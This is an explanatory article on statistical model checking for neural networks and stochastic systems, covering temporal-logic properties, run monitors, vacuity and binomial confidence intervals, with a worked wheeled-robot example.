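# Statistical Model Checking of Neural Networks and Stochastic Learned Systems

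## What statistical model checking does and what it needs

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system with some randomness does what its designers require. A user states the requirement precisely enough for a program to check it, runs the system many times, and uses the number of runs that satisfy the requirement to infer the probability that a run will do so. The method also limits the chance that the answer is wrong. Computer scientists devised it in the early 2000s for systems such as communication networks, where delays and failures occur at random. *A survey of statistical model checking* (Agha and Palmskog, 2018) gives a typical requirement that the probability of more than five messages piling up in a queue within some time limit must stay below 0.01. Researchers now also apply the method to neural networks, because large networks are easy to run but hard to prove anything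 about.

A small wheeled robot has to cross a furnished room. Ten times a second, a neural network takes in the robot's distance readings and the direction of the goal, and outputs a speed for each wheel. The designers require that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal within 20 seconds without touching anything. The same inputs always produce the same wheel speeds, so the network adds no randomness. The randomness comes from where the robot starts, how noisy its sensors are and how well the floor grips.

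### From runs to a probability

A run, or trace, is one sampled execution of the system. For the robot, a simulator draws a starting spot, a floor grip and a stream of sensor errors, then plays out up to 20 seconds of driving. The property is true of a run if the robot reaches the goal within 20 seconds without contact, and false otherwise. A monitor (a program that decides whether a run satisfies the property) marks the run 1 if the property is true and 0 if it is false. A run gets a 0 if the robot would need 20.5 seconds to arrive, or if it drives into a table leg. The threshold θ, here 0.99, is a requirement on all possible runs taken together, so no single run can meet or violate it.

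If the runs are independent and drawn under the same conditions, the marks are independent too, and each is 1 with the same unknown probability p. This p is the satisfaction probability, and 1 − p is the failure probability. If x of n runs satisfy the property, x/n is the natural estimate of p. In *Statistical model checking*, Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019) distinguish between asking what p is, which calls for an estimate with an interval around it, and asking whether p reaches θ, which calls for a yes or no. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014) point out in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* that an interval can also answer the second question if θ lies outside it. The answer is yes if θ is below the interval and no if θ is above it. Other tests answer only the yes-or-no question. For example, Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates a ratio after every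 run and stops once the ratio crosses a limit.

The inference works by ruling out values of p that would make the observed marks improbable. Suppose 100 runs all succeed. A robot that fails one time in twenty (p = 0.95) would produce this result with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, so the user can reasonably rule out that value. A robot that fails one time in a hundred (p = 0.99) would produce it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, so the 100 successes leave the designers' question open.

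This arithmetic does not depend on how the system works inside. *SMC-ES* (2026), which describes a way to train controllers and check them by sampling, presents this as a theorem. Let f be any function that takes a random input and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let ε and δ be two small numbers. There is an algorithm that always finishes, and if it has found no failing input by then, the probability of failure is at most ε with confidence at least 1 − δ. The theorem holds whether f is a one-line formula or a network with a billion weights connected to a physics simulator. A larger network makes each run slower but does not increase the number of runs needed.

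### What "probably approximately correct" means

Suppose the robot succeeds in 993 of 1,000 runs. The estimate is 0.993, which is above the 0.99 threshold, but luck could account for the margin. An exact 95% interval extends from about 0.986 to 0.997, which includes 0.99, so the designers can't yet tell whether the robot meets the threshold.

Two numbers describe how good such an interval is, its half-width ε and its confidence level 1 − δ. The confidence level is the guaranteed minimum share of intervals that would contain p if the whole procedure were repeated many times. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in the phrase "probably approximately correct", which means that the interval is no wider than 2ε and contains p with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability describes the procedure, not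 any one interval. If a thousand teams each repeated the exercise on the same robot at a confidence level of 0.95, about 950 or more of their intervals would contain p, but no team could tell whether its own interval did. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if it meets this guarantee for every possible p, and they found that many existing tools do not.

The confidence level accounts only for the chance that the sampled runs are unrepresentative. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025), which applies the method to information leaking from computer processors, attributes the possible mismatch between claim and truth to the randomness of the sampled executions. The claim can also be wrong for other reasons, such as an inaccurate simulator. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a million more runs will only give a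 more precise estimate of the wrong p.

### Computing p from the whole model

An older technique, probabilistic model checking, computes p instead of estimating it. It works on a model, most simply a Markov chain: a set of states, a starting state, and for every state a probability distribution over the states that can come next. What happens next depends only on the current state, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. To find the probability v(s) of ever reaching the goal from state s, a checker solves one equation per state:

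v(s) = Σ T(s, s′) · v(s′), summed over all next states s′

Here T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value v is 1 in goal states and 0 in states from which the goal can't be reached. For example, if a robot at each step reaches the goal with probability 0.90, hits a wall and stops permanently with probability 0.02, and stays where it is with probability 0.08, then v = 0.90 + 0.08v, so v = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. Sampling would converge to the same number, but the equation accounts for every possible run, so its answer needs no confidence level.

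*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) checks controllers with the model checker Storm. It starts with a Markov decision process, a model that has both random steps and choices with no assigned probabilities. Once a policy makes those choices, the model becomes a Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability that a property holds over the whole chain, up to a small numerical error.

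Large chains are a problem for an exhaustive checker because it has to represent every state that matters. A sampler needs a constant amount of memory however many states there are, as Budde and colleagues note. The robot's position, heading and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible states, and even a crude grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has 10¹² cells. Some neural systems can still be checked exactly. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) treats a text-generating network as a Markov chain and computes exact probabilities for each input with PRISM, another checker. This requires the network's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas a sampler needs only the finished text.

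### Where the method came from

In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed sampling as an alternative to such numerical methods in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. They studied systems that change state at random moments, and no symbolic method existed for the more complicated of these. Their procedure requires only sample executions. It answers the yes-or-no question, and the user sets a limit α on the probability of rejecting a property that holds and a limit β on the probability of accepting one that does not. In *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, Younes and Simmons (2006) acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a correct result but can bound the probability of an incorrect one.

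Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) showed how to estimate p in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*. Their tool, APMC, calculates the number of runs in advance from ε and δ, which the 2002 procedure could not do. They compared it with PRISM on the dining philosophers problem, in which philosophers around a table share forks, each needs two forks to eat, and the protocol must not leave everyone hungry forever. Both tools ran on one desktop computer with 512 MB of memory.

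| Philosophers | States in the model | APMC (sampling) | PRISM (exhaustive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 35 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10⁹ | 125 s | 12 s |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10¹⁹ | 387 s | 137 s |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 531 s | 2,470 s |
| 30 | – | 823 s | out of memory |
| 100 | – | 8,364 s | out of memory |

Sampling was much slower than exhaustive checking on small models. But each extra philosopher multiplies the number of states by about nine, and sampling becomes faster somewhere between 20 and 25 philosophers. The hardware is now very old. A modern machine could handle more philosophers before running out of memory, but the number of states would grow at the same rate. The two methods also give different guarantees. An exhaustive checker can confirm that somebody eats with probability one, while APMC, with ε = 0.01, could only place the probability within 0.01 of one. PRISM has since added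 its own sampler, which its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends for very large models on which normal checking is infeasible.

A third early paper, *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004), has the field's present name in its title. It was written with large deployed networks in mind, which an analyst can watch but cannot restart at will. Its algorithm therefore works from a fixed collection of traces. It returns either "don't know" or a verdict with a p-value, which measures how easily a wrong verdict could have arisen by chance. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* accepts the need for this where traces come only from observation, but argues that anyone who can simulate the system is better off with the approach of Younes and Simmons, which gives full control over the probability of error. An analyst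 with a neural network in a simulator is normally in that position. Driving logs from robots already at work in people's homes are closer to the case Sen and colleagues considered.

### Proofs about the worst case

Tools such as Marabou and α-β-CROWN prove that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a given set. These statements involve no probability, so a single bad input makes them false, however rare it is. A sample of a thousand inputs would almost certainly miss one that turns up once in a billion draws, so a worst-case proof is the stronger result where one is available. But *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* points out that these tools cover a single forward pass, meaning one computation from input to output. The robot's 20 seconds contain 200 forward passes, with physical motion between them. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in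 *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, add that formal proofs about neural controllers often depend on the network's architecture, the system model and the complexity of the state sets involved, and that simulation-based checks scale better to nonlinear systems.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network behaves safely, rather than estimating that probability from samples. One of its test cases is a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, which is tiny by current standards.

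Another approach is to verify a simpler model that imitates the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains decision trees to imitate neural policies, verifies the trees, and then runs the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes to check whether the results carry over. The collision rate was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks, and the rate of reaching all targets was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. The paper describes the safety figures as agreeing within 95% intervals, but the printed tree values fall outside the networks' intervals, though only slightly for collisions. It also proves that the network's probability of a violation exceeds the tree's by at most the number of steps in an episode times the share of decisions on which the two differ. With 100 steps and 99% agreement,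 that bound is 1, which holds for any two probabilities, so the useful evidence about the networks themselves came from sampling.

### The three preconditions

Sampling has conditions of its own. Reijsbergen and colleagues list three:

1. A user can generate runs according to a well-defined probability distribution.
2. With probability 1, each run takes a finite time to generate, and a finite time suffices to test whether it satisfies the property.
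3. The system leaves no choice open, or a scheduler (a rule that resolves every open choice) settles each one.

Statistical model checking needs a probability distribution to draw samples from. For a trained network, the randomness can come from several sources. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same picture the same label, so all the randomness has to come from the choice of pictures. For a controller, it usually comes from the environment. Curcio and colleagues draw the starting state uniformly from a region and add a random sequence of disturbances, while the network and the equations of motion stay deterministic. A language model usually samples its next token at random, so runs vary even with a fixed prompt, and a user may randomise the prompts as well. Melatti remarks in the university lecture slides *Statistical Model Checking* that some authors reserve the term "statistical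 model checking" for systems with probabilistic steps, while others also apply it to deterministic systems.

Whatever the source of randomness, p depends on both the network and the input distribution, from which initial states, inputs, noise or prompts are drawn. If the robot starts only in the empty half of the room, p goes up even though the network's weights are the same. A phrase like "all realistic rooms" defines a distribution only once someone writes a program that samples rooms.

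The runs must also be independent of how the network was trained and selected. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) fixes the learned policy and the solver settings first, then draws the test episodes independently of training and model selection. If a team instead tries fifty versions of the robot's network on the same 1,000 runs and keeps the best scorer, it has selected partly for luck, and the winner's score of 993 is weaker evidence than the same score from a network chosen beforehand.

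**Each run must produce a verdict in finite time.** The robot's 20-second limit guarantees this. Without it, the property would be "eventually reaches the goal", and the monitor could never reach a verdict on a robot that circled a table forever. Younes and Simmons put time bounds into their properties for this reason. A sampler can sometimes detect that a run has entered a set of states it will never leave, but according to Budde and colleagues this requires storing the visited states, which gives up the memory advantage of sampling. A classifier's run always ends because it is a single forward pass, while a text generator needs a cap on length.

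**The model must leave no choice open.** If a person may walk through the room, and nobody can say when or with what probability, then there is no single p. Its value depends on whether the person stays out of the way, steps in front of the robot, or does something in between. Reijsbergen and colleagues mention a less obvious case, in which two events are scheduled for the same instant and no rule decides which comes first. Training settles the robot's own choices, because the network is a policy, but not those of people or other machines. A simulator has to make those choices somehow to produce a run, even if its user hasn't thought about them.

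### The decisions, in order

For the robot, a user has to settle the following, all of it before the first run that counts.

1. **The system.** Which version of the weights, and the simulator or the physical robot? Any later change to the network starts the work again.
2. **The input distribution.** Starting spots might be uniform over a marked area, with stated ranges for floor grip and sensor noise. The furniture either stays put or comes from a random generator.
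3. **The property.** "Reaches the goal" needs a distance and "touches nothing" needs a definition of contact, so that the monitor never has to guess.
4. **Open choices.** The user can ban the person from the room, give the person's movements a probability distribution, or ask for the worst case over all of them, which takes other methods.
5. **The question.** An estimate of p is more informative; a decision on whether p reaches 0.99 can be cheaper when p is far from the threshold.
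6. **The tolerated error.** For an estimate this means ε and δ. A half-width of 0.05 would be useless here, since even a perfect record would leave 0.95 possible. For a decision it means α, β and an indifference region, a band around 0.99 inside which the error limits do not apply.
7. **The statistical method and the stopping rule.** Watching the results come in and stopping at a flattering moment breaks the guarantee of most methods.
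8. **The tool.** Its default settings may use a different method from the one the user has just chosen.

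## Stating the property and checking it on one run

A run of an image classifier is one input and one output, so its property can just compare the output label with the expected one. A run of the robot lasts up to 20 seconds, and its property has to cover what happens, in what order and by when. Computer scientists write such properties in temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

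### Always, eventually and until

Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2010), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, use bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL), in which every temporal operator has a time limit. The simplest formulas compare a variable with a number. For example, c ≤ 0 means that the robot touches something, where c is its clearance from the nearest object in metres. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and three temporal operators:

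- **Until:** φ U≤t ψ is true if ψ becomes true at some moment within time t, and φ is true at every step before that moment.
- **Eventually:** F≤t φ is true if φ is true at some moment within time t. It is short for "true U≤t φ".
- **Always:** G≤t φ is true if φ is never false within time t. It is short for ¬F≤t ¬φ.

Let g be the distance from the robot's centre to the goal, and suppose the designers count anything up to 0.3 metres as arrival. Two formulas then fit the English sentence "reaches its goal within 20 seconds and touches nothing":

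F≤20 (g ≤ 0.3) ∧ G≤20 (c > 0)

(c > 0) U≤20 (g ≤ 0.3 ∧ c > 0)

The two formulas give different results for a robot that arrives after 12 seconds and rolls into a wall at 15. The run violates the "always" formula but satisfies the "until" formula, because contact after arrival no longer counts. If the robot switches off on arrival, the "until" formula is the better choice, and the example uses it from here on. The formula repeats c > 0 on the right because "until" requires its left side to hold only before arrival. Without the repeat, a robot that hit the wall at the moment of arrival would satisfy the formula.

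A quick way to catch such differences is to write out a few short runs by hand, decide the correct verdict for each, and check whether the formula gives that verdict. This check matters even more when a language model drafts the formula. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. They warn that such translations usually have valid syntax, so a parser won't catch the errors.

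### How long a run has to be

The time limits in a formula also determine how much of a run the monitor needs. Zuliani and colleagues compute this length, #(φ), from the inside of the formula outwards. A comparison has length 0. "Not" leaves the length unchanged, "and" and "or" take the larger of their two parts' lengths, and "until" adds its own time limit t to the larger of its two parts' lengths. Any two runs that agree up to time #(φ) get the same verdict.

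The answer for the robot's requirement is 20 seconds. When one temporal operator is nested inside another, their time limits add up. Suppose the designers also want the robot's clearance to return above 0.2 metres within two seconds whenever it falls below 0.1 metres.

G≤20 (c < 0.1 → F≤2 (c > 0.2))

This formula needs 22 seconds, since a tight spot at second 20 leaves the robot until second 22 to recover.

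A monitor may report that a property holds only because the run is too short to test it. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives the example of a property that must always hold from 2.2 to 4.2 seconds, on a signal that ends at 2.4 seconds and has its last sample at 2.0. The formula evaluates to true because the window contains no sample that could violate it. A run cut short by a simulator crash could be counted as a success in the same way.

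### A score instead of a yes or no

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to real-valued signals in continuous time. Its time windows can have a start as well as an end, so F[5,10] means "at some moment between 5 and 10 seconds from now". It also defines a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula.

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, write each basic comparison as f ≥ 0, so that f itself is the margin. For the robot the two margins are c for clearance and 0.3 − g for arrival. The rules for everything else replace "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum:

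| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | f at time t |
| ¬φ | minus the value of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then; keep the highest result |

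The run satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. Donzé and Maler also prove that if the value is r, any other run whose margins all stay within |r| of the original's gets the same verdict. The size of the value is harder to interpret when the margins have different units, because a minimum over metres and degrees depends on the choice of scale.

The robustness value captures little about timing. A robot that arrives after 19.9 seconds can get the same value as one that arrives after 12, even though a short delay would make the slower robot fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

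Statistical model checking counts verdicts, so it uses only the sign of the robustness value. The size of the value is still useful for finding near misses to inspect.

The designers must decide how to treat a value of exactly zero. Donzé and Maler count it as satisfied, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive. If the robot's simulator does not let solid objects overlap, the clearance during a collision is exactly zero, and a monitor that accepts zero will pass every collision. The designers can avoid this by requiring at least a millimetre of clearance or by using the simulator's own contact signal.

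### The robot's run, row by row

Suppose the goal is at (6.0, 0.0) and a table leg stands at (3.0, 0.0), with nothing else nearby. The robot has a radius of 0.20 metres and the leg has a radius of 0.05 metres, so the clearance is the distance between their centres minus 0.25 metres. The simulator produces ten rows a second, and the table shows one row every three seconds.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | g (m) | c (m) | 0.3 − g | Value so far | Best value still possible |
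|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.0, 0.4) | 6.01 | 2.78 | −5.71 | −5.71 | 0.30 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.4) | 4.52 | 1.30 | −4.22 | −4.22 | 0.30 |
| 6 | (3.0, 0.4) | 3.03 | 0.15 | −2.73 | −2.73 | 0.15 |
| 9 | (4.5, 0.4) | 1.55 | 1.30 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0.15 |
| 12 | (5.8, 0.1) | 0.22 | 2.55 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

In each row, the "until" rule takes the smallest of three numbers: the arrival margin, the current clearance and the lowest clearance so far. At 6 seconds these are −2.73, 0.15 and 0.15, so the result is −2.73. At 12 seconds they are 0.08, 2.55 and 0.15, so the result is 0.08. The value so far is the highest result up to that row.

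The last column shows the highest score the run could still achieve. The arrival margin can never exceed 0.30, and once the robot has passed the leg with 0.15 metres to spare, the score cannot rise above 0.15. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) calls the range between the last two columns the robust satisfaction interval. Once the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the monitor can stop.

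In this run, that happens at 12 seconds, when the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.15 and the verdict is yes. If the robot had passed the leg at a height of 0.2 on the map instead of 0.4, and the simulator allowed overlap, the clearance at 6 seconds would have been −0.05. The best possible value would then also be −0.05, and the monitor could stop with a no. With the "always" formula, the monitor can return a no just as early, but it can't return a yes until the full 20 seconds have passed.

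Ending a run this way does not bias the statistics, because the remaining seconds could not have changed the mark. Deshmukh and colleagues saved 10% to 20% of simulation time in most of their experiments, with less than 1% overhead. Their simulations typically took hours.

A monitor that only gives a yes-or-no verdict runs much faster than one that tracks the interval. In *mstlo*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) timed both on a formula with an "eventually" of 100 seconds inside an "always" of 1,000 seconds. The early yes-or-no verdict took about 0.27 microseconds per sample, and the interval took 469. Both monitors apply fixed rules, whereas a learned monitor, such as a language model that judges whether an answer is harmful, makes mistakes of its own.

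### A collision between two samples

*RTAMT* (2025), which presents a monitoring library for robotics, notes that a formula's discrete-time robustness covers only the sampled instants, so a monitor can miss anything that happens between them.

If the robot drives past the same leg at 0.5 metres per second, this time with its centre only 0.24 metres from the leg's centre at the closest point, it scrapes the leg by a centimetre and stays in contact for 0.28 seconds. If the log has one row every half second, the nearest rows may fall 0.125 metres before and after the closest point. The clearance is about two centimetres in both rows, so the monitor passes the run. Interpolating the robot's position and then recomputing the clearance would reveal the scrape. Interpolating the clearance directly would miss it, because a straight line between the two values stays at two centimetres.

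Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which samples are enough to show that the continuous run satisfies the formula. Let Δ be the longest gap between samples, and let E(Δ) be the most that any margin can change between two moments Δ apart. The robustness value of the samples must exceed E(Δ). The monitor must also widen each "always" window by Δ at both ends and narrow each "eventually" or "until" window by the same amount. The samples must be close enough together for these windows, which is guaranteed if Δ is less than a third of the shortest one, and the run must be long enough to cover the adjusted formula.

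A distance cannot change faster than the robot moves, so here E(Δ) is 0.5 × Δ. With a sample every half second, the score would have to be above 0.25, so a score of two centimetres would be too low to prove anything. With ten samples a second, the score must be above 0.05, and the run in the table achieves this. With only the five printed rows, the score would have to be above 1.5, so those rows could not show that the robot avoided the leg.

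A run that satisfies the formula but falls short of E(Δ) is undecided. The user can replay it with the same random draws and a smaller time step. If that takes too much computation, the user can mark the run 0, which can only lower the estimate of p.

### A requirement that nothing tests

Suppose people may walk through the room, and the designers add a rule that the robot must stop within one second whenever someone comes within a metre. If d is the distance to the nearest person and v the robot's speed, the rule is:

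G≤20 (d < 1 → F≤1 (v = 0))

The formula is correct, but if the simulator never puts a person in the room, d < 1 is never true and every run satisfies the rule, even if the robot cannot brake. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes a property as vacuous if part of it is irrelevant to whether the system satisfies it. In this case, the designers could replace "the robot stops" with "the robot speeds up" and get the same 1,000 successes.

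*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses a second formula to detect the problem. This formula states that the condition never occurs, which for the robot is G≤20 ¬(d < 1). Any run that satisfies it gives the designers no information about stopping. The fault is in the runs, so checking the original formula alone would miss it.

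Partial vacuity is more likely in practice and harder to notice. If a person comes close in only 12 of 1,000 runs and the robot fails to stop in three of those, the success rate is 0.997. Among the runs where the rule applied, it is 9 out of 12, or 0.75. Both rates are correct, but a designer who cares about braking needs the second one. The user should therefore report how often the condition occurred, or choose an input distribution in which it occurs more often.

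### "Eventually" without a time limit

Without the 20-second limit, a finite run can confirm that the robot eventually reaches its goal but can never refute it. A finite run can only refute an unlimited "always" property.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, solve this for finite Markov chains by watching for a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that can all reach one another and that a run can never leave. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters one. If the goal is not in that set, the run can no longer reach it, so the answer is no.

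The monitor cannot be sure from observation that a set has no exit, but it can limit the chance of error given a lower bound on the chain's transition probabilities. Suppose every possible transition has probability at least 0.01. If the set had an exit, at least one of its states would lead out with at least that probability. After the run has taken 688 transitions from each state in the set without leaving it, the chance of having missed an exit is at most 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.001. Budde and colleagues point out that these tests use up part of the permitted error δ, leaving less for the estimate of p.

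This does not help with the robot. Its position varies continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and the transition probabilities have no positive lower bound. In practice, one can set a generous time limit, as Thomsen and colleagues also recommend. Any run that arrives within ten minutes arrives eventually, so the limit can only lower the probability of arriving. For an "always" property, the limit can only raise the probability, so the result may be too optimistic.

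### Probabilities inside the formula

The requirement as a whole also includes the threshold, which logicians write with a probability operator: P≥0.99[φ] is true of a state if runs from that state satisfy φ with probability at least 0.99. The operator comes from two logics, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which counts time in steps, and continuous stochastic logic (CSL), which uses real time. Because P≥θ[φ] is itself true or false of a state, both logics allow it inside another formula. For example, the designers might require that the robot almost never gets into a position from which it is unlikely to get free:

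P≥0.99[ G≤20 P≥0.9[ F≤5 (c > 0.5) ] ]

The inner part means that, from the current state, the robot will have half a metre of clearance within five seconds with probability at least 0.9. One run isn't enough to check this, because it shows only one of the state's possible futures. The monitor has to start a new batch of simulations from the state at each of the run's 200 steps and use each batch to test whether the inner part holds there. Any of these tests can give the wrong result, so the mark for the run can be wrong too.

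Younes and Simmons worked out how such errors affect the outer test. Let a be the largest probability of marking a good run 0, and b the largest probability of marking a bad run 1. If p is the true probability that a run is good, the probability q that the monitor marks a run 1 lies within these limits:

p(1 − a) ≤ q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose the outer test has an indifference region from 0.985 to 0.995, so it must distinguish a robot with p = 0.995 from one with p = 0.985. If a and b are both 0.01, q could be as low as 0.98505 for the better robot and as high as 0.98515 for the worse one. These ranges overlap, so no number of runs can guarantee the right decision. If a and b are both 0.001, the two limits are about 0.9940 and 0.9850, and almost the whole gap remains.

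That accuracy takes a lot of computation. The monitor marks a run 1 only if all 200 inner tests return yes, so a single wrong no makes it mark a good run 0. To keep a at 0.001, each test may wrongly return no with a probability of at most 0.001/200, or 0.000005. The limit on a wrong yes can stay at 0.001, because a bad run passes only if the test errs at a moment when the inner claim is false. These limits don't hold for states whose inner probability falls inside the inner test's indifference region around 0.9. The simulator must also be able to restart from any state along the run, which rules out driving logs and makes a physical robot impractical.

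Zuliani and colleagues avoid all this by allowing only one probability operator, on the outside. The robot's original requirement fits that form:

P≥0.99[ (c > 0) U≤20 (g ≤ 0.3 ∧ c > 0) ]

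## Estimating a probability from a fixed number of runs

A monitor reduces each run to a 1 or a 0, so the estimate depends only on the number of runs n and the number of successes x. In the simplest procedure, the user fixes n in advance, carries out every run and only then looks at x. The user has to decide how large n should be and which formula to use to turn x into an interval for p.

### The Okamoto bound

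In 1959 Okamoto proved a limit on how often the estimate x/n lands far above p:

P(x/n − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Swapping the roles of successes and failures gives the same limit for landing far below p. The probability of missing by ε or more in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−2nε²). If that is to be no more than δ, then

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a half-width of ε = 0.01, the number of runs n must be at least ln(40)/0.0002 = 18,444.4, so the user needs 18,445 runs. Halving ε quadruples n, but raising the confidence to 99.5% (δ = 0.005) increases n only to 29,958.

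The bound is loose when p is near 0 or 1 because its proof uses the same worst-case variance for every p. For any s > 0, the probability that x exceeds its expected value np by at least nε is at most e^(−snε) times the average of e^(s(x − np)). That average is at most e^(ns²/8), whatever p is. The resulting bound, e^(−snε + ns²/8), is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The 8 comes from the largest variance that a 0-or-1 mark can have, which is 1/4 and occurs at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 the variance p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, but the bound still uses 1/4.

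### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bound on it. The interval excludes a value of p as too low if x or more successes would have probability below δ/2 under that value, and as too high if x or fewer would. It contains all other values of p.

Suppose the designers retrain the robot's network, and the new version fails in 4 of 1,000 fresh runs. If p were 0.989, the probability of 4 or fewer failures would be about 1.5%. That is below 2.5%, so a 95% interval excludes 0.989. If p were 0.99, the probability would be about 2.9%, so the interval includes 0.99.

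The two ends of the interval have a compact formula:

lower limit = B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x)

Here B(u; a, b) is the u-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, the value that a draw from that distribution falls below with probability u. Statistics libraries have a function for it. If no run succeeds, the lower limit is 0, and if every run succeeds, the upper limit is 1.

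We can see why the beta distribution appears by drawing n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting a success for each one below p. At least x runs succeed exactly when the x-th smallest number is below p. The x-th smallest of n such numbers has a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1.

The interval misses the true p with probability at most δ. It excludes p only when x is high enough or low enough to reject p, and each of these cases has probability at most δ/2.

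The interval's width depends on the number of successes x, which the user does not know when choosing the number of runs n. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the interval is widest when half the runs succeed, so the user can choose the smallest n for which even this widest interval is narrow enough. For 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.01, Budde and colleagues report that this takes 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 under the Okamoto bound. For a reliable robot that failed in only 97 of the 9,701 runs, the half-width would be about 0.002. The user still has to complete all the runs, because stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough breaks the confidence guarantee.

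*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Okamoto interval computed from the same data. If a value of p is at least ε above x/n, Okamoto's inequality limits the probability of x or fewer successes to δ/2, so the exact calculation excludes that value too. The same argument works below x/n. For estimating a probability, the Okamoto bound's only advantage is that a user can work it out on a pocket calculator.

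### Coverage and the unsound intervals

Coverage is the probability, for a given p and n, that the procedure's interval contains p. One can calculate it without simulation because x has only n + 1 possible values. One computes the interval for each value and adds up the binomial probabilities of the values whose intervals contain p. A sound method keeps this sum at or above 1 − δ for every p.

The textbook formula, often called the normal or Wald interval, fails this test. With p̂ = x/n, its 95% version is

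p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one and the unknown variance with an estimate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that, for a failure probability of 0.005, the 95% Wald interval has a coverage of 0.945 with 591 runs but only 0.792 with 592. After one failure in 591 runs, the interval extends to 0.005006, which just includes the true value. After one failure in 592 runs, it extends only to 0.004997. The probability of exactly one failure is 0.153, which accounts for the entire drop in coverage.

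Many textbooks allow the formula when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or both at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that even requiring at least 10 of each is not enough, because the lowest coverage of the 95% interval is still at most 0.926 in the limit of very large n.

The formula works worst for systems that rarely fail. If every run succeeds, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point p = 1. A robot with p = 0.999 completes 100 runs without a failure about 90% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval from 100 runs contains the true value of p only about 10% of the time.

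Two popular alternatives avoid this collapse. The Wilson interval tests each candidate p using that candidate's variance, p(1 − p)/n. The Agresti-Coull interval adds about two successes and two failures to the counts and then applies the normal formula. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for up to 40 runs and the Agresti-Coull interval for more. They wanted short intervals with coverage close to the stated level, and accepted that it sometimes falls below. Budde and colleagues list both intervals as unsound because coverage can be high on average over all values of p but too low for the value a user's system has.

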